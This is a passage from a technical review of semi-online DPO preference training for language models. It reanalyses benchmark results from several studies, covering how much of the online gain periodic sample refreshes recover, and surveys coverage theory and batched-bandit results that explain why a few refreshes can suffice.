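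They trained models with DPO at $s$ = 1, 10, 100 and ∞, and with fully online GRPO for comparison. They tested each model on the NuminaMath test problems and two standard benchmarks, Math500 (500 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems from an American school competition). Each model answered every problem 50 times. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with standard errors in parentheses, and the share of the online gain recovered, calculated from those averages.

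| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO, $s = \infty$ | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |
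| *Recovered share, $s = 100$* | 104% | 91% | 154% |
| *Recovered share, $s = 10$* | 70% | 94% | 63% |

We can judge whether two scores really differ by comparing the gap between them with its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

By that test, the result is clearest on NuminaMath. Both semi-online runs score about 3 points above offline DPO, or roughly four standard errors, and at most 0.3 points below online DPO. On Math500, the run with $s = 100$ beats offline DPO by 2.6 standard errors and the run with $s = 10$ by 1.8. The two runs are only about one standard error apart, so their recovery of 104% and 70% of the online gain is little evidence that one setting is better than the other.

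On AMC23, online DPO leads offline DPO by 4.1 points, which is fewer than two of the 40 problems and about half a standard error. That difference is too small to establish that an online gain exists, so it is meaningless to say that semi-online DPO recovers 154% or 63% of it.

The uncertainty of a recovered share follows from the errors of its three scores, $\sigma_{\text{semi}}$, $\sigma_{\text{on}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{off}}$:

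$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{semi}}^2 + R^2\,\sigma_{\text{on}}^2 + (1-R)^2\,\sigma_{\text{off}}^2}}{\text{online score} - \text{offline score}}$$

For Math500, this gives 104% ± 35 at $s = 100$ and 70% ± 29 at $s = 10$. For NuminaMath, it gives 91% ± 19 and 94% ± 21, respectively. All four estimates are compatible with full recovery and with losing a fifth of the gain.

The three DPO runs with refreshed samples differ by 1.7 points, which is less than the 2.4-point range Lanchantin and colleagues found when they varied the number of responses per prompt in GRPO. In those GRPO runs, accuracy on Math500 was 55.7% with four responses, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

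### The chat results

For chat, the prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Lanchantin and colleagues trained at $s$ = 1, 5, 10 and ∞ and evaluated the models on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with a fixed competitor's, and the win rate is corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts. They ran each benchmark with two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

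The columns in the published table alternate between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the header wrongly groups the two AlpacaEval columns before the two Arena-Hard columns. This is clear from a second table in the paper, which lists online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge at 62.8 on AlpacaEval and 50.4 on Arena-Hard. The scores below are in the corrected order, with standard errors for AlpacaEval and 95% intervals for Arena-Hard.

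| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 (1.3) | 21.3 (−2.2, +1.7) | 32.0 (1.6) | 27.8 (−2.1, +1.8) |
| Offline DPO, $s = \infty$ | 53.2 (1.5) | 38.3 (−2.8, +2.2) | 39.4 (1.7) | 38.2 (−2.1, +2.9) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 (1.0) | 59.4 (−1.6, +1.4) | 61.1 (1.6) | 43.0 (−1.6, +1.6) |
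| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 (1.2) | 60.7 (−1.9, +2.4) | 58.5 (1.5) | 49.8 (−2.2, +2.2) |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 (1.0) | 60.1 (−1.8, +1.6) | 62.8 (1.5) | 50.4 (−1.7, +1.9) |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 (1.2) | 55.0 (−1.7, +1.8) | 59.1 (1.4) | 54.3 (−1.5, +1.6) |
| *Recovered share, $s = 10$* | 95% | 97% | 93% | 39% |
| *Recovered share, $s = 5$* | 85% | 103% | 82% | 95% |

The header error also affects the paper's text, which reports that online DPO improves on offline DPO by 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. With the columns in the right order, the improvements are about 58% and 44%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

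The online gain here is 12 to 30 points, much larger than in math, so the recovered shares are more precise, with standard errors of roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. On three of the four measures, both semi-online runs beat offline DPO by 19 points or more, far more than chance would explain. In total points across all four measures, the $s = 10$ run recovered 87% of the online gain and the $s = 5$ run recovered 90%.

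The exception is the 39% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. The run with $s = 10$ scored 43.0 there against 50.4 for online DPO, a gap several times larger than the judging error. But GPT-4-1106 rated the same two models almost equal, at 59.4 and 60.1. GPT-4o may penalize something in the $s = 10$ model's answers that GPT-4-1106 does not, or one evaluation may have gone wrong. Without this measure, the overall share for $s = 10$ rises from 87% to 95%.

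Arena-Hard with GPT-4o is also the only chat measure on which GRPO came first. GRPO beat online DPO by 3.9 points on that measure but lost by 3.7 to 7.9 points on the other three. The choice of judge can therefore change which of these two fully online methods scores higher.

### Why the uneven pattern suggests noise

Scores don't fall consistently as the interval $s$ grows, though they should if staleness were holding semi-online training back. On chat, under both judges, the run with $s = 10$ beat the run with $s = 5$ on AlpacaEval but lost to it on Arena-Hard. On Math500, the run with $s = 100$ did slightly better than the run with $s = 10$, although its samples were on average about eleven times as stale.

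Some of these gaps are too large to be evaluation noise. The run with $s = 5$ trailed online DPO by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106, or nearly three standard errors, so the two models probably differ in quality. Stale samples are unlikely to be the cause, because the run with $s = 10$ used older samples and trailed by only 1.5 points.

Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. Two runs with the same settings rarely produce the same model, because the prompt order and the sampled responses are random. Lanchantin and colleagues report one trained model per setting, and their error figures cover only variation in the evaluation. On math, for example, they estimated the error by having the same trained model answer the same problems more than once.

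*BPO* gives a rough idea of how large these differences can be. Xu and colleagues repeated each run three times, and the standard deviations for their DPO and BPO runs ranged from 0.4 to 4.4 points of win rate. Their model and tasks were different, but if the Llama chat runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs with the same settings would typically differ by almost 3 points, which is about the gap between $s = 5$ and $s = 10$ on AlpacaEval.

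The recovered shares are also not independent, because they all use the same offline run and the same online run. In seven of the eight chat comparisons, the semi-online run scored below the online one. Less frequent refreshing may slightly lower scores, or the single online run may have happened to turn out well, which would lower every share. Only repeated training runs could tell these explanations apart.

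### Limits of the central study

The chat and math experiments test different ranges of $s$ and share only one semi-online setting, $s = 10$. On chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable with their settings and chose shorter intervals, noting that 32 updates already amount to a full pass through the 1,000 prompts. There is therefore no chat score between $s = 10$ and offline training. At $s = 10$ the run still refreshes its samples 149 times, so the chat results show that training can skip nine out of ten refreshes, but don't show that a few would be enough. The evidence for long intervals comes only from the math runs, where updates to the reference model may account for part of the online gain.

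Repeated prompts may inflate the online gain on chat. In 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each, a run goes through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. Online and semi-online runs generate new responses on every pass, while an offline run with one stored pair per prompt would reuse the same 1,000 pairs. Some of the offline run's deficit could therefore come from a lack of variety rather than from the age of the samples. A control run that keeps drawing new responses from the starting model would help separate the two, since its responses would vary but wouldn't reflect later updates to the model. Math training has a far larger set of problems, so it should suffer less from repetition, and its online gain was also smaller.

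The shares also depend on how the study picked its chat models. Lanchantin and colleagues saved several checkpoints per run and kept the one with the highest average length-corrected reward on about 470 held-out prompts. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it compares every run at its best checkpoint, so a run that peaks early and then deteriorates can score as well as one that stays at its peak. The shares therefore reflect how good a model each interval can produce, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it does so or after how many updates.

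Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results come from one starting model, and they attribute this to limited computing resources. For the same reason, they used only online DPO when training on math and chat together, so the study has no semi-online result for mixed rewards.

### One extra round of labels

The frequency experiment in *BPO* avoids the problem of repeated pairs because the policy uses each pair only once. To find out how often a developer needs to go back to human labelers, Xu and colleagues fixed the total number of labeled pairs and changed only the number of collection phases. With two phases, the starting model supplies the first half of the pairs and the partly trained model supplies the second half.

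*Semi-online preference optimization* reports results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks. On TL;DR, which consists of Reddit summaries, training ran for 600 updates split into 1, 2, 6, 15 or 600 phases, or intervals of 600, 300, 100, 40 and 1 updates. On Helpfulness, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, it ran for 150 updates split into 1, 2, 3 or 150 phases. As in the paper's other experiments, the same reward model both labeled the pairs and judged the results. The table shows win rates against human-written reference texts, with the standard deviation over three training runs in parentheses.

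| Training | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (one phase) | 72.0 (2.4) | 82.2 (4.4) |
| BPO, two phases | 80.2 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.4) |
| On-policy DPO, fixed reference | 77.2 (0.4) | 90.6 (0.9) |
| BPO, new pairs at every update | 89.5 (1.4) | 93.5 (0.4) |
| *Two phases, share of BPO's online gain* | 47% | 61% |
| *Two phases, share of DPO's online gain* | 158% | 82% |

Compared with offline DPO, a single refresh halfway through the run raised the win rate by 8.2 points on summaries and 6.9 on dialogue, with no additional labels. Xu and colleagues emphasize that this matches or beats ordinary on-policy DPO, which collects new pairs at every update. Semi-online DPO leads by 3 points on summaries, but the two-phase runs varied by 2.3 points, so with three runs each, "matches" is the safer claim. On dialogue, on-policy DPO is nominally 1.5 points ahead. The gain over offline DPO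 is also less certain on dialogue than on summaries, because the three offline dialogue runs differed so much.

The two shares at the bottom of the table measure different things. The comparison with ordinary DPO gives 158% and 82%, but ordinary DPO keeps its reference fixed while the other method updates it, so some of the apparent recovery comes from updating the reference. The comparison within BPO keeps the method the same and gives 47% and 61%. By this stricter measure, one refresh captures about half of the gain from constant refreshing. That is still a lot for one refresh, since only the second half of such a run differs from offline training.

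Even the stricter measure doesn't isolate the effect of sample age, because the reference model changes along with the samples, and that change can help on its own. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the frequency experiment with a fixed reference model.

Unlike the Llama results, BPO's win rates improved with more frequent data collection. The two sets of results cover different ranges, so they conflict less than they seem to. The longest semi-online interval in the Llama chat runs was 10 updates, which gave 149 refreshes. The two-phase BPO runs had only one refresh, after 300 updates for summaries and after 75 for dialogue. Recovery that rises steeply with the first few refreshes and then levels off would produce both patterns. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 50, but they are hard to compare directly because BPO trained small adapters and Lanchantin and colleagues trained the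 whole model.

### Sampling every 32 updates

A third study, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, September 2025), appeared a few months after the Llama sweep. It chose its sampling interval by trial and error, to get a strong online DPO baseline for its own method. For instruction following with Llama 3 8B, sampling once every 1,024 prompts, or every 32 updates, gave the best results. Sampling at every update was slower, cost more and gave worse results.

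In each round, the current policy writes eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them. The best and worst responses to a prompt form a pair if their scores differ by more than a small threshold. This filter removes about 18% of the pairs. At the end of the round, the program saves the policy and loads the copy as both the policy and the reference model for the next round. The run uses 12,288 prompts, so it has twelve rounds and repeats this refresh eleven times after the start.

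The "online DPO" in *Humanline* is therefore semi-online DPO with $s = 32$ and a moving reference. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.0%, compared with 18.1% for offline DPO. *Humanline* gives no scores for the other sampling intervals, so we can't calculate how much of the online gain it recovers. If sampling at every update really was worse, that share would be above 100%.

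This is useful support for moderate intervals because it comes from a separate group with a different reward model and different prompts. It is weak evidence that semi-online training *beats* online training, because the statement about intervals is a remark in an appendix on how the baseline works, and a single learning rate or $\beta$ may suit one interval better than another.

It also helps explain the instability that Lanchantin and colleagues saw on chat. A round in *Humanline* covers only a twelfth of the prompts, whereas the Llama run at $s = 100$ would have gone through all its prompts about three times between refreshes. The Llama run also had a fixed reference and a $\beta$ ten times smaller. These differences make it hard to say in general how many updates are too many for chat.

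### The online gain itself varies

The share of the online gain that semi-online DPO recovers is informative only alongside the size of that gain, which differs widely between studies. On AlpacaEval, refreshing the samples added 7 points in *Humanline* and 30 in the Llama sweep with GPT-4-1106 as the judge. Both studies started from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, but they used different judges and reward models, and the Llama sweep trained on about five times as many pairs. The gain also depends on the loss. In the summarization experiments in *BPO*, with a fixed reference model, on-policy samples added 5 points for DPO, 9 for SLiC and 15 for IPO.

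An experiment in *Humanline* with a larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, shows that the quality of the offline data can also change the gain. The experiment used DPO on two offline datasets that had the same prompts but responses from different models.

| Training of Gemma 2 27B | AlpacaEval win rate | Lead of refreshed sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, responses from Llama 3 8B | 48.6 | 17.9 |
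| Offline DPO, responses from Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| DPO with refreshed samples | 66.5 | – |

Better offline responses cut the apparent online gain almost in half, though the two offline runs also used different values of $\beta$. A hypothetical run with fewer refreshes that scored 62 would recover 75% of the gain measured against the first offline run, but 55% measured against the second. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same change of dataset made almost no difference to offline DPO, which scored 18.1 with one dataset and 18.6 with the other. Lanchantin and colleagues used responses from the starting model in their offline runs, so their recovered shares may not apply to a developer who has a dataset from a stronger model.

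The amount of feedback also affects the online gain, at least outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to protein structure models, with a limited number of calls to a scoring program. On the test protein, online and offline DPO did about equally well with 100 calls. With 1,000 calls, online DPO averaged 0.71 on the TM-score, a measure of structural similarity from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. If language models behave similarly, a short experiment could show no online gain to recover, and a long one could show a gain that keeps growing. An interval that recovers 95% of the gain in a run of 1,500 updates might recover more or less in a longer run. No study has measured the share recovered at several run lengths.

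### Adoption and replication

Other groups have adopted semi-online preference training because of these results. Hou and colleagues, who use the method for protein design, cite the Llama sweep as showing that it is "as effective as pure online training." This slightly overstates the evidence, since semi-online training recovered about 90% of the online gain on chat, and the estimates for math have wide error margins. They also sample at a higher temperature than they use for evaluation to get more varied sequences, which changes the data in a way the sweep didn't cover. Qian and colleagues chose periodic refreshes so that the preference pairs would reflect their vision-language model's current weaknesses.

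*CoRe* (2026) describes an industrial system that rewrites search queries for a large video platform and is trained in phases, with one set of preference pairs per phase. The paper reports that this experience is consistent with earlier findings that semi-online training closes most of the gap to on-policy training. Successes like this show that the method is practical, but measuring how much of the online gain it recovers requires an offline run and an online run with otherwise identical settings, which these reports lack.

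As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the DPO sweep on another model family. The 2026 studies that vary sample age mostly concern reinforcement-learning losses. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model fell with every algorithm tested when updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a modified GRPO with 1,024 updates between refreshes, a setting that Lanchantin and colleagues had left to future work.

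## Why can a few refreshes be enough?

In experiments so far, the first few refreshes often bring a large part of the online gain. The main theoretical explanation is that after a little training, a model writes better responses, and it learns more from comparisons between better responses. Theorists describe this in terms of *coverage*, which is how well samples from the behavior policy include the responses the best policy would give.

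Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a simple definition. Let $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ be the set of best responses to prompt $x$. The coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of samples the policy needs to produce one best response, so lower is better. A model that finds the best response to a prompt 5% of the time needs 20 samples on average. Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model succeeds half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, it needs 2 and 100 samples, so its coverage is 51.

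### What one round does to the next batch

Suppose a model's responses to some prompt are excellent, decent or poor, with rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The model initially produces these with probabilities of 2%, 28% and 70%. With $\beta = 1$, we get the best policy by multiplying these probabilities by $e^4$, $e^2$ and 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose also that the first round of training gets halfway to this policy, so that the multipliers are $e^2$, $e$ and 1 instead.

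| Model that writes the responses | Excellent | Decent | Poor | Samples per excellent response | Excellent–decent pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 28% | 70% | 50 | 11 |
| After one round | 9% | 47% | 44% | 11 | 87 |
| Best policy | 28% | 54% | 18% | 3.5 | 303 |

The last column counts the pairs that teach the model to tell an excellent response from a decent one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler has an 88% chance of preferring the excellent one. Estimating that chance from 11 such pairs gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 from 87 pairs. A developer would need about 7,800 pairs from the starting model to collect 87 of them, instead of 1,000 from the refreshed model. One refresh therefore makes each new pair nearly eight times as useful for learning this distinction.

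A second refresh, after training had reached the best policy, would multiply the count by only another factor of 3.5. Further refreshes would add nothing, because the sampler would already match that policy.

### A theorem on the number of rounds

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem about DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, a labeler picks the better response in each pair, and the next policy minimizes the DPO loss on those pairs alone. The reference model stays fixed at the starting model $\pi_0$.

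The policies have a simple form:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that describe a response, and training adjusts only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. The starting model has $\theta = 0$, and the best policy has weights $\theta^*$ within a distance $R$ of zero. The aim is to find weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^*$. If two policies' weights differ by $r$, their probabilities for any response differ by a factor of at most $e^{2r}$. So if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every probability is within about 22% of its target. If $R = 10$, the starting model's probabilities can be off by a factor of up to 485 million.

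The theorem also assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the best policy can be written in the form above. That policy's responses must vary along every direction in feature space, because comparisons give no information about a feature on which the responses never differ.

For the same reason, Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features vary. A sampler has coverage $C$ if, in every direction, the features of the best policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as those of the sampler's. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among policies within a distance $r$ of the best one. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$. The proof also requires $C(r)$ to grow in a regular way, and it is enough for $\sqrt{C(r)}$ to be convex.

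The central step bounds the distance $r_{k+1}$ after a round by the distance $r_k$ before it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k), \qquad A = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2}\,\ln\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest amount by which the best policy's responses vary in any direction. This is the Euclidean version of the result, and it holds if $r_{k+1}$ is at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$. The error depends on the coverage of the model that wrote the batch. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still.

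The constant $A$ is far too large for the formula to predict a real run. With $d = 10$, $R = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is at least 28 million even without the logarithm. The formula still shows how the error shrinks, so the example below keeps only the factor $1/\beta^2$, which gives $A = 100$. The example assumes $C(r) = e^r$ and 90,000 pairs per round.

| Rounds completed | Bound on distance from the best policy | Largest possible error in a response's probability |
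|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | factor of 485 million |
| 1 | 4.9 | factor of 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.40 | factor of 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.034 | 7% |

Nearly all the progress comes in the first three rounds. After that, the number of pairs per batch limits further progress. If the starting model generated all 360,000 pairs, the same formula would give a remaining distance of 2.5, or a factor of about 140.

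The process also needs a minimum batch size to get started, here about 88,000 pairs. With 20,000 pairs per round, the bound after the first round would be 10.5, which is no better than where the model began. A batch with too few good responses can't reliably move the policy toward them, and refreshing helps only once the policy has moved.

By the theorem, once each batch exceeds such a threshold, the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size, so about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough. Kim and colleagues proved that any offline method needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. If $\beta$ is about $1/R$, on-policy DPO needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $\ln(R/\varepsilon)\,C(R)$ pairs, whichever is larger. The next table uses $R = 10$ and $C(R) = e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and leaves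 out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Rounds, $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ | Pairs, offline | Pairs, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 22,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 million | 101,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 220 million | 1 million |

Refreshing reduces the number of samples needed only when the model has to get beyond a rough approximation. At low accuracy it doesn't help, because either method must first draw enough samples to find good responses at all. At high accuracy, both methods need a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and refreshing's advantage approaches a constant factor of $C(R)/R^2$, here about 220.

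This offline rate agrees with earlier work, though the earlier rate looks better because it measures error differently. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a bound of order $1/\varepsilon$, given good coverage, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in the training objective. That shortfall grows with the square of the distance between the weights.

### Batches of different sizes

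The batches can differ in size. The number of pairs a round needs to cut the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. This number is large at the start, when coverage is poor, small in the middle, and large again at the end, when the estimate must be precise.

Kim and colleagues therefore propose a schedule in which the batches shrink geometrically for about $\ln R$ rounds, followed by one large final batch. The schedule requires coverage to worsen faster than the square of the distance, as it does under exponential growth. The number of rounds then no longer depends on $\varepsilon$. In the example above, batches of 90,000, 45,000 and 1,000,000 pairs bring the distance from 10 to 4.9, then 0.56, then 0.013. Three batches of a million pairs each would bring it to 0.010, which is only slightly closer, and would use more than two and a half times as many pairs.

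If a run uses each pair once, this means a long first interval, shorter ones in the middle and a long last one. Lanchantin and colleagues and *BPO* kept the interval constant within each run, so their sweeps don't test this idea.

Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds can be enough, whatever the starting model's coverage, if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads its samples over all the features. The required batch size is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, and a developer could generate the fixed half before training. The fixed distribution is difficult to choose, because their method solves a separate optimization problem over the possible responses to every prompt.

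### Older results on learning with few policy changes

The idea that a learner can do well while changing its policy only a few times is older than language-model training. Its simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options with unknown average rewards. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. In the batched version, the learner makes $T$ choices in $M$ batches and sees the results only at the end of each batch.

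Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, determined how the regret depends on $M$. They assume normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and that no option is worse than the best by more than $\sqrt{K}$. Then for any $K \ge 2$ and any $M$ from 1 to $T$, there is a strategy with batch boundaries fixed in advance for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \text{polylog}(K,T)\cdot\sqrt{K}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

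where polylog stands for a power of logarithms of $K$ and $T$. They also proved that no strategy with fixed boundaries can beat $\sqrt{K}\,T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$ in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The exponent falls quickly as $M$ grows. The last column below gives its effect for a million choices, without the factors that involve $K$ and logarithms.

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Regret for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
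|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Four batches come within a factor of 1.6 of updating after every choice. In general, about $\log \log T$ batches are necessary and sufficient, and this number hardly grows with $T$. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) had already found this for two options.

Stricter standards require more batches. If the gaps between the options are fixed and $T$ grows, the best possible regret grows only as $\log T$. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm that achieves this with about $\log T$ batches, and using $T$ batches instead improves the regret by at most a constant factor. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that one or two batches can't achieve the best long-run rate.

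The best batches for a bandit grow over time, whereas those of Kim and colleagues shrink before the final one. If a bandit makes a million choices in three batches, the first two end after about 2,700 and 139,000 choices. The first batch has to be short because its choices are uninformed and regret includes every poor choice made while learning. Preference training is judged by the final model, so a poor response during training wastes only the compute and labeling spent on it.

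A similar result holds for the total number of policy changes in multi-step reinforcement learning. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) modifies Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After an initial phase, the modified version changes its behavior in a state only when the number of times it has tried an action there has grown by a fixed factor. If that factor were 2, a million tries would trigger about 20 changes. The regret bound is the same as for the ordinary version, but the number of policy changes grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

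A few deployments may not be enough for long tasks, however. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) assume that each time a learner deploys a new policy, it can collect a large but not exponentially large number of attempts, $N$. They proved that some tasks with $H$ steps and $d$ features require at least on the order of $H/\log_d(NH)$ deployments. With 50 steps, ten features and two million attempts per deployment, this expression is about six. The learner can't study the late steps until it has a policy that gets through the early ones, and each deployment lets it reach only a few steps further.

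DPO theory avoids this limit by treating a whole response as one choice, but long tasks are still hard because coverage is poor. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, one attempt in 35 succeeds. The refresh then helps a lot, but only if the first batch contained enough successes to learn from.

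### When training makes coverage worse

Fresh samples don't guarantee better coverage. Huang and colleagues, who define response coverage in a 2026 paper, also analyze REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. They construct a case with a single prompt in which the starting model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. The average reward rises steadily during training, but the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small before it recovers. The number of steps REINFORCE needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

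This can happen because the gradient for each response is proportional to its current probability, so a common response that is better than average can gain faster than a rare one that is even better. The proof uses exact gradients, which is equivalent to drawing unlimited fresh samples at every step, so more frequent refreshing would not prevent the problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to allow a high final reward is too weak to protect the best response.

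Periodically resetting the reference model does work, because each round makes a modest improvement on the last policy, under a strong penalty, and these improvements add up. If each round comes close enough to its own optimum, about $\beta \ln(2\mathcal{C})/\varepsilon$ rounds bring the average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the starting model's coverage. With $\mathcal{C} = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 46 rounds at $\beta = 1$ and 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, though a smaller $\beta$ makes each round harder to solve.

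This result also helps explain why old samples do little harm within a round as long as the policy stays close to the model that generated them. For policies of the same simple form as above, the strong penalty keeps the policy's probabilities within a constant factor of that model's. Training on one batch for the whole round therefore preserves coverage, as does drawing a new batch at every step.

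Kim and colleagues advise against resetting the reference in DPO, because repeatedly tilting the policy toward high rewards ends in a policy that gives only one response. Huang and colleagues disagree because they want the highest reward, whereas Kim and colleagues want a particular distribution that keeps some of the starting model's variety.

Coverage theory also depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, and with unlimited data, DPO would find the same best policy regardless of which model wrote the responses, so refreshing only saves samples. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and shows, mainly for a related preference loss called IPO, that the choice of sampler changes what the model learns. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the model mostly writes A, C wins the most comparisons and training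 favors it. Once the model mostly writes C, training favors B, and then A again. Chen and colleagues proved that repeated rounds can oscillate like this when the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. When preferences are consistent, the same settings can make the model lose nearly all its variety. Their analysis of DPO found similar behavior.

### How well the theory fits the experiments

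Kim and colleagues tested their theory by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on three rounds of chat data. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, with each gain smaller than the last. Three passes of offline training reached 41.3%. On Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model kept improving over five rounds, while its offline counterpart stopped improving after the first pass. The offline run reused the first round's pairs, so it had only a fifth as many different pairs. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of fresher samples with that of more data.

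The theory predicts that gains will level off. The share of competition problems that Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane's model solved at least once in eight attempts, a rough measure of coverage, also leveled off. The theory also predicts that offline data from a model closer to the best policy will narrow the gap to online training, as happened in *Humanline* with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

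However, the theorem doesn't show that five refreshes are enough in a real run, because its rounds are much larger than most refresh cycles. Each of its rounds ends at the exact minimum of the DPO loss on a large new batch. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues at $s = 10$, a cycle consists of ten small gradient steps on 320 prompts. It may take dozens of these cycles to make as much progress as one round in the theorem. Iterative DPO, with its long rounds, is the closest match to the theorem.

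The theorem also doesn't compare semi-online training with fully online training. In the theorem, each round uses only its own batch, which must be larger than the threshold, and the 32 pairs in a single update would fall far below it. Real training avoids this problem because the policy's weights retain what it learned from earlier batches. The theorem helps explain why semi-online DPO beats offline DPO, but not why it recovers about 90% of the online gain on chat. The batched-bandit theorem does compare a few updates with constant updating, but for a much simpler problem.

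The theorem's usefulness also depends on how coverage grows with distance from the starting model, which is unknown. The best policy moves further from that model as $\beta$ shrinks, so reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 increases $R$ from about 10 to about 100. This adds only $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to the number of rounds. But if coverage grows as $e^R$, the minimum batch rises from about $e^{10}$ pairs to $e^{100}$, which is more than anyone could collect. Lanchantin and colleagues trained successfully at $\beta = 0.01$, so coverage in real language models must be far better than this worst case.

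Kim and colleagues' warning about moving references has only weak support so far. They trained the same Llama model with REBEL, a loss that uses the previous round's policy as its reference. The model's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five, a drop smaller than this benchmark's typical standard error of about 1.5 points. In *BPO*, a moving reference raised win rates. That result is compatible with the warning, because win rates increase with a stronger tilt toward preferred responses and do not account for a loss of variety.

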